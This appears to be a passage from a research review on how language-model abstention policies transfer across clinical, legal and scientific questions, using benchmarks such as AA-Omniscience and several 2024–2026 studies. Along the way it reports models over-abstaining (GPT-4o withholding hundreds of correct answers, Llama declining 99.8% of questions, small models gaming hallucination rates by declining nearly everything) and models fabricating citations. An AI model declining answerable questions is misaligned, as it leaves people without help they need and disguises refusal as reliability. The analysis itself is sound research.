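Participants without an assigned model, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those assigned one. Having a model made no clear difference to whether participants chose the right action, which about 43% did. Given the full scenario, the models chose the right action in only 56% of cases, although they named a relevant condition in about 95%.

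The commonly quoted fall from 95% to 34% combines two losses that matter differently for abstention. The first, from about 95% to 69%, occurred in the models' own replies, and missing information seems to have caused much of it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Missing details raise the base error rate even though the model's medical knowledge is unchanged. A policy tuned on complete exam questions would not have been trained to recognize incomplete messages.

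The second loss, from 69% to about 34%, came after the model had named a relevant condition, which participants often left out of their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. An abstention policy that withheld the weaker suggestions might have made that choice easier, but the researchers didn't test one. They measured accuracy and how people used the advice, and did not score abstention.

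Bean and colleagues also examined whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They selected exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios, but the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well participants did. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than those of real participants and correlated only weakly with them. A developer who adjusts a threshold on simulated patients would therefore probably set it too low. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions might recover some of the missing information.

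### What happens after a model declines

Most of these experiments end when the model abstains, but in a clinic someone still has to care for the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates two alternatives to giving a diagnosis. The model can ask for more information when a fact about the patient is missing, or hand the case to a clinician when the question is beyond its knowledge. If a measure counted both as abstention, a model could get a perfect score by sending every incomplete case to a busy specialist. In *DoC* (2026), the clinician leads the conversation while the model listens and repeatedly decides whether it has enough information to commit to a diagnosis, so waiting only delays the diagnosis.

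In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded written answers to clinical questions and could abstain. The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, as instructed. Among the language models, the link between difficulty and abstention varied. According to the paper, how often a model abstains does not show whether it abstains on its likely errors. Determining that would require the kind of test that Sinha and McDonald ran.

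*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) is closer to a real test of transfer. Its system learns a clinic's prescribing rules from a small set of that clinic's notes and can leave a case for a specialist. The paper reports accuracy for each of two patient groups, counting only the recommendations that the system is confident enough to keep. Comparing the groups at the same confidence level shows whether a given score corresponds to the same accuracy in both, which an average over both would hide.

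Abstaining can also cause harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. A benchmark that scores every abstention as zero doesn't count this harm, so a threshold tuned on it would make the model abstain too often in a clinic where doctors find abstention reassuring.

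## Evidence from legal and scientific questions

To compare abstention across professions, researchers must give the same models the same instructions in each field and grade the replies the same way. AA-Omniscience comes closest to this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

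The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) ask for short facts that only an expert would be likely to know. For example, a law question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and another question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult. The models cannot look anything up during the test. The prompt tells them to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

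Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of each are c, p, i and a, the main score is

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The benchmark deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. A model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for errors so that declining everything would rank lower. That would reduce the confidence threshold to 33%, even further below what a hospital or a law firm would want.

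The benchmark also reports

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

### From hallucination rate to sensitivity

Most of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly are ones it would get wrong if it had to answer, so one minus the hallucination rate is roughly the sensitivity of abstention, the share of would-be errors on which the model abstains. This estimate is slightly too high because it counts partly correct answers as abstentions and assumes that the model would have got every declined question wrong.

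Nobody grades the answers that a model withholds, so the published figures don't show how many would have been right. For a cautious model, this hardly affects the estimate of sensitivity but makes specificity very uncertain. On the current version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers 48 of every 100 questions correctly and about 2 incorrectly, and it declines or only partly answers the other 50. Its hallucination rate of 4% implies a sensitivity of 96%, assuming it would have got all 50 wrong, and its specificity would then be 100%. If it would have got 10 of them right, its sensitivity would still be 95%, but its specificity would be 83%.

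An older result suggests that Argon withholds some right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50% of the benchmark's original questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model that scored far lower on Artificial Analysis' overall index, got 55%. If Argon knows at least as much as the earlier model, it withheld at least 5 of every 55 answers it could have got right, so its specificity is at most 91%.

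The table shows four leading models on version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. Most figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The rest are calculated from the formulas. The last two columns leave out partly correct answers.

| Model | Net score | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
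| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 69% | 90% | 24% |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score but very different abstention policies. Out of 100 questions, Fable gives 20 more right answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. These cancel out in the net score, but few lawyers would consider that an even trade. If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, Argon and Carbon both score about 40, while Opus drops to about −4 and Fable to −20. Opus and Fable would then do worse than a model that never answers. These scores assume that the models would be no more cautious if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

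A low hallucination rate does not guarantee reliable answers. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of the 36 models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, while GPT-5 got 39%. Of the answers Haiku gave, about 58% were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. Haiku declined up to three quarters of the questions it would have gotten wrong, but there were so many of these that its remaining errors still outnumbered its right answers. By September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, far below that of every leading model, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining nearly every question.

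### The same model on revised questions

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in the four weeks after the end of September 2026. Over the same period, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% and its selective error from 13% to 4%.

The new version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says in its description of the method that it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was nearly the same on both, at 51% on the old version and 50% on the new one.

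The removal of faulty questions could explain Argon's drop. If the answer key is wrong and a model gives the true answer, the grader records a confident error. A few such questions have little effect on the results of a model that makes many mistakes, but they can account for most of the recorded mistakes of a model that makes few. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 7.5 per 100 questions to about 2. If five of every 100 original questions were faulty in this way, removing them would have eliminated two thirds of Argon's errors but only about a quarter of Astra's 19 per 100. Removing the easy questions cannot explain the drop, because questions that a model answers correctly do not enter the hallucination rate.

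That explanation is a guess. The new questions may suit Argon better, or Google may have changed the model, which only selected users could access at the time. Whatever the cause, a developer who used Argon's selective error on one version to predict its selective error on the other would have been wrong by a factor of three. The two versions share an author, a format and a list of domains, so a hospital's or law firm's own questions would differ from either version much more than the versions differ from each other.

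### Leaders by domain

No model led in every domain of the original test. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Lower rankings also varied by domain, with Grok 4 Fast seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model by its results in their own domain.

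That is sensible advice for choosing a model, but it says little about whether abstention transfers. The domain comparison uses the net score, which mixes knowledge with caution, as the tie between Argon and Fable shows. A model could lead in law because it knows more law or because it declines more of the legal questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis also scales the colors in its domain chart separately for each domain, from the best model to the worst, so the colors rank models within law but don't show whether those models hallucinate more often in law than in health.

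The benchmark probably understates the differences between professions, too. The questions in all six domains have one short answer and include all the necessary context. The researchers also selected questions that leading models found hard, which makes the domains' base error rates more similar. Real legal work includes easy questions about procedure, hard ones without a settled answer, and questions that rest on a misunderstanding.

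Across 86 models, net scores on the published questions of version 1.1 and on the private ones have a correlation of 0.991. The two sets are meant to be samples of the same material, so this shows that the sample is representative, but it isn't evidence of transfer to another domain.

### Prominent and obscure cases

In law, a model's accuracy varies with how well known a case is. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of cases from the US district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They asked four models questions ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided and how the decision related to another one. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated on 58% of them and Llama 2 on 88%.

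Those models are long out of date, and the rates should not be applied to current ones. The pattern of better performance on newer and more prominent cases, and on cases from more prominent jurisdictions, is more likely to last, presumably because more has been written about them. The 58% is an average over the cases that Dahl and colleagues sampled, and the rate varies with the mix of cases even within a single profession. A constitutional lawyer who mostly asks about famous rulings would have seen fewer errors, and a tenant with a dispute in a local court would probably have seen more.

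An abstention threshold set on famous cases would work on obscure ones only if the model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled to judge how certain they should be unless the researchers recalibrated their confidence afterward, which gives reason to doubt that it did. Recalibration needs graded examples, and well-known cases are the easiest to collect and grade, so the correction could easily be too small for obscure cases, where errors are most common.

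The accuracy of a model's citations also varies with the type of source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested models on the essay part of the exam, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent they mentioned. Of the references to precedents, 66.9% were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws.

With a gap that wide, the overall rate can depend heavily on the mix of sources. At those rates, an essay that cites one precedent for every nine laws would have 20% false references, and one that cites equal numbers of each would have 41%. The paper reports that criminal procedure had the highest rate of any subject, 41.4%. The models may know criminal procedure less well, but they would also produce about that rate if they knew it as well as the other subjects and half of their references there were to precedents.

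The number of references also differed greatly between models. Under the same prompting method, o3 gave 552 references, 22.8% of them false; Claude 3 Opus gave 356, 5.1% false; and GPT-4o gave 166, 10.2% false. Leaving out a doubtful citation is a form of abstention that a count of refusals would miss. But GPT-4o gave less than half as many references as Claude 3 Opus and twice the share were false, so its lower count did not come from being better at identifying sound references.

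### Research tools that search before answering

Legal publishers sell tools that retrieve cases and statutes before a language model writes the answer. Some have advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. Casetext claimed that its controls made its assistant either answer from reliable sources or not answer at all, which describes an abstention policy.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with more than 200 preregistered legal questions and reviewed the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused, did not address the question, or gave no proper citation for its factual claims. In the table, the figures marked "about", "under" or "over" are partly derived from the others, since the three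 outcomes must total 100%.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often when measured over all questions. In the last column, which is closer to selective error, Ask Practical Law AI is twice as bad as Lexis+ AI and no better than Westlaw. It gave few false answers because it gave few complete answers of any kind, so a buyer who saw only the 17% would have mistaken its frequent refusals for reliability.

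The comparison has some weaknesses. It counts answers without citations as incomplete, even though the lawyer still receives them, so not all incomplete replies are abstentions. Ask Practical Law AI relies on its publisher's own collection of practical guides. If many of the questions fell outside that collection, the tool was right to decline them, and a firm that used it for the topics it covers would see fewer refusals. The products have also changed since 2024.

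Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is especially hard in law, and their reasons apply equally to using retrieval as a signal for abstention. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The old ruling is real and famous, and its text closely matches the question, so a policy that answers whenever it finds a closely matching source would answer with full confidence. Whether a ruling applies depends on its date, the court and the jurisdiction, and text similarity need not reflect any of these. Thakur's models made the same kind of error in a much simpler setting when they mistook a page about one Minecraft creature for a page about another.

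Some legal questions have no definite answer in any document because no court has decided them. They are unanswerable in the sense used here, but a search will usually return something on a related point.

### False premises

Magesh and colleagues also gave Ask Practical Law AI a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case. They tried this question before their main test, so it is not in the table.

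Questions with false premises and questions about obscure cases pose different problems for an abstention policy. If someone asks for the holding of a little-known district court ruling, the answer exists but the model doesn't know it, so the right reply is "I don't know". The model's guesses will probably vary between attempts, and a policy that samples several answers can detect this variation.

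If someone asks why Ginsburg opposed a decision that she joined, the question has no answer, though the model may know how she voted. The model should correct the premise, because saying "I don't know" would leave the person with the false belief. Sampling several answers is also less likely to help, because every attempt starts from the same false statement and may repeat it. The result would resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect, except that the falsehood came from the user.

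Dahl and colleagues found that models often accepted false premises. They attribute this to a conflict between being faithful to the prompt and being faithful to the facts, since a reply can't be both when the prompt contains a false statement. They add that the right balance may depend on the user. People without a lawyer most need protection from false statements of law, while experienced lawyers are better able to spot them. Under the threshold rule, the same error would therefore count as more harmful for a person without a lawyer.

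The share of false premises also depends on who is asking. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who represent themselves in court often describe their claims in everyday words or rely on popular misconceptions about the law, and predicts that models will accept those misconceptions and build on them. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the prediction fits what Bean and colleagues saw when members of the public described symptoms to a chatbot. An abstention policy set on questions written by lawyers would have been exposed to few false premises. The questions in AA-Omniscience are supposed to have none, since each has a single correct answer, so a low hallucination rate on that benchmark is not evidence that a model will correct a mistaken client.

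### Current models on legal questions

Tests of newer models have mostly measured accuracy. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law, covering seven types of user. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in October 2026 with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1%. These scores suggest that models still often answer specialized legal questions incorrectly, but they do not show how many of those wrong answers the models would withhold if they could abstain.

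Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives AI agents 120 tasks from the legal technology company Harvey, in 24 areas of practice. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is stricter than ordinary grading, but an agent that submits nothing also gets no credit. Because an error is penalized no more than declining, the threshold rule implies that the agent should always try. A high score shows that a model can do careful legal work, but not whether it would decline work it can't do.

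*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) counted abstentions in a test drawing on 1,200 years of Islamic legal traditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer than 15% of the questions wrongly, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B answered between 38% and 43% wrongly. All the models rarely abstained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood out slightly by declining 3.66% of the questions, most of them in one task. If the two weakest models declined no more often than that, abstaining prevented at most about 9% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have given.

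Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 48% on AA-Omniscience, meaning it declined or partly answered about half of the questions it did not get right, yet it hardly ever declined on the Islamic law questions. Part of the explanation is that it presumably made fewer errors on the Islamic law questions, so it had fewer to decline. The rest could come from the AA-Omniscience prompt, which includes a statement that declining is better than being wrong, or the model may be worse at recognizing its own errors in Islamic law.

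### A difference between legal fields that disappeared

Researchers have to be sure that a difference between domains is real before they attribute it to an abstention policy. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a difference that was not real. The study used a database to check whether the legal provisions that models cited existed. With the first version of the database, the models seemed perfect in constitutional law, good in criminal law, and worst in family and labor law. They also scored badly in military law, and recent wartime statutes seemed to explain why.

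The pattern disappeared when the citations were checked again with a much fuller database. In 31 of the 35 combinations of model and legal field, every citation was confirmed, and the other four scored at least 96%. Family and labor law had scored poorly because the first database contained few provisions from those codes, so it flagged genuine citations as false. Constitutional law had scored perfectly because the first database had no category for constitutional provisions, and the software accepted all of them without checking them.

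Clinical researchers call this problem an imperfect reference standard, and here the imperfection varies by domain. A developer who used the first database to set an abstention policy would have made the model decline more questions about family law and none about the constitution, with no basis for either decision. The fuller check is also limited because a provision can exist without supporting what the model says about it. Magesh and colleagues counted this kind of error, which may be why their rates are so much higher.

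### Scientific questions

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models fabricated the following shares of references in different scientific fields.

| Field | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The scientific field made more difference than how the researchers framed the request. The paper attributes the order of the fields to training data. AI researchers post much of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with few readers. This would parallel the gap between famous and obscure court cases.

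The paper on legal citations suggests a second explanation. A journal that rarely appears in the training data may also rarely appear in the databases that researchers use to check whether a reference exists, so some of the engineering references could be real but missed by the check. That would narrow the gap between the fields, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The odds that a reference is fabricated are 2.8 times as high in structural engineering as in AI. Taken at face value, that gap would be enough to make a policy exceed its error limit. Suppose a policy withholds doubtful references, and 5% of those it releases in AI are fabricated. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same in structural engineering, 13% of the references it released there would be fabricated.

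Fewer science benchmarks let models decline to answer. LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, offers the option "insufficient information" and reports both accuracy on all questions and precision, the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. Together, these give coverage and selective error. For example, a model with 40% accuracy and 80% precision answered half of the questions and got a fifth of those wrong. The two figures do not give sensitivity, because the declined questions again have no graded answers.

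Newer science benchmarks often test whole research tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 such tasks, and an agent passes one only if its work passes every check. An agent that declines a task gets the same score as one that fails it, as with Harvey's legal tasks. These benchmarks have become a main measure of scientific ability, but they don't reward a model for learning when to abstain.

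There is less evidence on calibration for expert science questions than one would expect, given that the data needed to measure it exist. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Its standard prompt asks models for a confidence score with each answer. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for a refined version with 1,000 questions, but its headline results give only accuracy overall, on reasoning questions and on knowledge questions, without using the confidence scores. A developer would want to know whether answers given with 90% confidence are right equally often on both types of question.

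Another of the company's tests does use confidence. It takes the exam's multiple-choice questions, adds an option to decline, and applies a score that Artificial Analysis calls the Decision Score. If p is the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer, and r is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, each question earns

50 × (1 + r − (p − r)²).

The formula is easier to understand as an average over thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and passing the question to someone else earns 100t points, where t is the threshold. The model answers if its confidence, p, is above t. Averaging the result over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives 100 × [pr + (1 − p²)/2], which is the same formula rearranged. An answer with 90% confidence earns 99.5 points if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. A model with no confidence in any answer would pass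 on every question and earn 50 points for each.

Averaging over thresholds avoids the main defect of AA-Omniscience's net score, which uses a single threshold of 50%. But the average gives every threshold equal weight, and only a tenth of the range lies above 90%, where a hospital or laboratory might want to set its policy. A model that is well calibrated at moderate confidence but overconfident at high confidence could still score well. For high-stakes use, an average over only the thresholds from 90% upward would be more informative, although it would depend on far fewer answers.

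### Policies carried into law or science

None of these legal and scientific studies sets an abstention policy on general questions and then tests it in law or science. The closest are Salem and colleagues, who tested fixed thresholds on school science questions, and Saeed and colleagues, who tested them on MMLU, both with small models. AbstentionBench's shortened GPQA questions tested only whether a model detects missing context, but most questions scientists ask a model are complete.

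Also, no one has measured whether a single model's sensitivity changes between law and science. Artificial Analysis could answer much of this with the grades it already has. It would have to publish how many questions each model answered correctly, partly correctly and incorrectly, and how many it declined, in each domain.

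## Setting a policy for a new domain

The legal and scientific studies don't show how a policy set on general questions performs in those fields, so a hospital or law firm has to set its own. It needs to know how much harm a wrong answer does compared with declining, which determines the minimum chance of being right at which the model should answer. It also needs to know how often answers at each confidence level are wrong on its own questions. A benchmark can't supply either figure. Suppose the minimum chance is 90%. If answers to the organization's questions are that accurate only at a confidence score of 0.97, the threshold should be 0.97, whatever it was on the benchmark.

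### What declining costs

Benchmarks usually score an abstention as zero, even though going without an answer can harm the person asking. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone injured in an accident who needs to know how long they have to file a claim. A friend who recently filed in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is near and the injured person cannot afford a lawyer.

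Suppose a right date does 1 point of good and a wrong one does 19 points of harm. If the person has a lawyer who will look up the date anyway, declining might do 1 point of harm, and by the rule given earlier the model should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the person has no one else to ask, declining might do 5 points of harm, which lowers the threshold to 70%. But someone without a lawyer is also less likely to notice a wrong date. If that roughly doubles the harm of an error, to 39 points, the threshold goes back up to 85%. A firm therefore needs to estimate both harms before deciding whether people with less help need a more cautious model or a less cautious one.

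The downside of declining also depends on what the model does instead of answering. Asking the user for a missing fact takes a few seconds, while a bare refusal may leave a patient with no help. It can even make the patient's care worse, since clinicians who saw that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians working alone. An organization can limit this harm by having the model forward the question with its reason for declining, which may be easier than improving the model's confidence scores.

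Over-abstention can be severe. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) recorded models' answers, then measured how often the models abstained when given the option. On 2,000 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of those it had answered wrongly and 65% of those it had answered correctly, withholding about 614 errors and 829 right answers. If abstaining does no harm in itself, this policy is worthwhile when an error does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If each abstention does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold rises to 3.7 times. Gemma 4 31B had the opposite problem. It abstained on only 17% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 14% of those it had answered correctly, so it withheld few errors, and its decision to abstain was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right.

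Salem and colleagues point out that a policy with the same error limit for every group of people will decline more questions from groups where the model makes more errors. This protects people in those groups from wrong answers but gives them less service, and an organization will notice the difference in service only if it tracks coverage for each group as well as errors.

### Telling the model the penalty

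If a model could adjust its own threshold, the organization would only have to state in the prompt how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. At each stated confidence target, the model has to give the most useful response that it is at least that confident in, but it doesn't have to report a probability. They leave open whether existing models can do this.

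The tests so far suggest that most models can't adjust how often they abstain to the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were often wrong. Their stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose. A good confidence score should stay the same, since a higher penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right, but the paper counts this as a lack of sensitivity to the penalty.

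The researchers then applied the cost rule outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for penalty size, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The rule relied on stated confidence, which was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, with an average gap of about 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A rule applied outside the model therefore needs error rates measured on questions like the ones it will be used on.

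Models respond to a reward for abstaining. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini different payoffs on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure facts. Whenever the model abstained, they had it give its best guess so they could grade the answer it had withheld. The table adds the threshold that would earn the most points under each set of payoffs.

| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Best threshold | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers given | Selective error |
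|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost no effect, although it moved the best confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99%. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer and the best policy was to answer none. The payoffs seem to make the model more or less cautious in general, so a hospital can't enter payoffs that reflect its real stakes and expect the model to use the matching threshold.

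The full method in *I-CALM* combines payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4 with a request for a confidence score and five short principles about honesty. Zong and colleagues report that it improved the targeting of abstentions, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, by an average of 28.7% over a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. The change ranged from a gain of 78% for Llama 3 8B to a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, with a gain of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The method avoids the worst results of a simpler prompt that asks the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, which led Llama to decline 99.8% of the questions. But with the full method, between 32% and 52% of the three models' answers were still wrong, so prompting alone would not make them safe for a clinic.

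Developers are also training models to follow a stated confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that most training methods build in a single attitude to risk, and that Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt to vary it, did not teach the model to behave differently at different targets. The paper's method aims to teach this without an outside rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training can improve a 4-billion-parameter model's calibration enough to match frontier models. If this work succeeds, one model could serve a pharmacy and a trivia app with different instructions. The pharmacy would still have to check, on its own questions, that answers given at a 95% target are right 95% of the time.

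### Designing a local test

Clinical researchers have worked out how to design test accuracy studies whose results apply in other settings. *Designing studies to ensure that estimates of test accuracy will travel* (Irwig, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2009) lists six questions to settle before such a study begins, and each has a counterpart for abstention.

| Question about a diagnostic study | Step in testing an abstention policy |
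|---|---|
| How do the researchers define the disease and the true diagnosis? | Decide what counts as a wrong answer and who will grade it |
| Do they want the test's overall performance or each patient's probability of disease? | Choose between measuring overall selective error and measuring the error rate at each confidence level |
| What are the population and the clinical problem? | Collect questions from the people who will use the model, at the point where they will use it |
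| Will the test replace another or add to it? | Decide whether the policy will replace human review or work alongside it |
| How far do they want to explain variation within their population? | List the features that might matter, such as subject and type of user, and record them for each question |
| How far do they want to know whether the results apply in other settings? | Include several departments or offices, and test the policy on one that was not used to set it |

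The definition of a wrong answer should separate questions the model would answer incorrectly from unanswerable questions, because a policy can be good at detecting one kind and poor at detecting the other. Graders should not know the model's confidence or whether the policy withheld the answer. They also need the withheld answers, which the organization can get by asking the model for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did.

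A few grading mistakes can sharply reduce coverage. Salem and colleagues randomly reversed some of the grades used to set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a 10% error budget. Reversing 5% of them cut coverage from 85% to 57%, and reversing 10% cut it to 9%. Most answers are right, so random mistakes mostly turn right answers into apparent errors. If 7% of answers are wrong, reversing 5% of the grades makes about 11% look wrong. The policy then becomes too cautious instead of too lax, which Salem and colleagues call a desirable property. This holds only for random mistakes. If a tired reviewer accepts fluent wrong answers, the model looks more accurate than it is, and the threshold will be too low.

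Which answers a hospital should grade depends on whether it needs the overall error rate or the error rate at each confidence level. If it sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of abstaining, it needs the error rate among answers near the threshold, and a random sample may contain few of those. If 100 graded answers near the threshold include 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. The hospital can save effort by grading more answers in that range and fewer where the model is nearly always right, as long as it calculates the error rate for each range separately.

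Measuring sensitivity takes many questions because only the would-be errors count. If a policy abstains on 40 of 49 would-be errors, its sensitivity is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 91%. At a base error rate of 12%, finding 49 would-be errors requires grading about 400 questions.

The local questions should include the vague and incomplete ones that benchmark authors leave out. One way to get them is to take consecutive questions from the log, as Lachs and colleagues took consecutive patients for their dipstick study. The test should also run the model exactly as it will run in use. When Salem and colleagues compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory, and set new thresholds, selective error stayed within the 10% budget, but coverage fell from 85% to 76% for Qwen and from 29% to 6% for Gemma. A firm that tests the full model and then installs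 a compressed one may end up with a very different policy from the one it tested.

The test has to measure different things depending on whether the policy replaces human review. If a pharmacist checks every answer anyway, the errors that matter are the ones the pharmacist would miss. A policy that catches only obvious errors would score well when tested alone but add almost nothing to the pharmacist's review.

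*Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002), by Irwig and the same colleagues, argues for studying a varied population when the results have to apply elsewhere, although researchers often prefer a uniform one because it makes results more precise. Studying a varied population shows how much accuracy depends on features the researchers named in advance, and how much variation those features leave unexplained. For abstention, the unexplained variation is the more useful warning. If selective error differs between two clinics even for questions of the same subject and length, something unrecorded is affecting it, and a third clinic could differ again. The 2009 chapter adds that such studies have to be larger than most diagnostic studies have been.

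Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend using separate groups of patients to develop a test and to evaluate it. An abstention threshold should likewise be set on one set of answers and checked on another, because the threshold that looks best on one set partly reflects luck.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reviewed 90 publications from 2021 on medical prediction models. In 33 of them, researchers tested a model at a different site, and in 18 they tested it at a different time. Whenever researchers looked at three or four kinds of change, they made the changes together, so they could not tell which one mattered. A hospital that installs a new model version and tests it only on the following year's questions will have the same problem, which it could avoid by running both versions on both years'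 questions.

### How many answers to grade

A local test can estimate a policy's error rate or go further and certify that the rate is within a limit. Certification requires enough graded answers that a policy over the limit would be unlikely to pass by chance. Suppose the limit is 10% and the organization accepts a 5% risk of certifying a policy that exceeds it. Even if the model makes no errors, the test needs at least 29 answers, because a model with a 10% error rate would get 28 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time. A 1% limit, which is closer to what a pharmacy would want, requires 299 answers without an error.

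Real policies make some errors, so they need more answers to pass. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answers give an 80% chance of passing when the true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%. These totals include only questions that the policy answers. With several groups, such as medical specialties, the 5% risk covers all the certificates together, so each one needs stronger evidence.

| Groups certified separately | Answers per group | Total |
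|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
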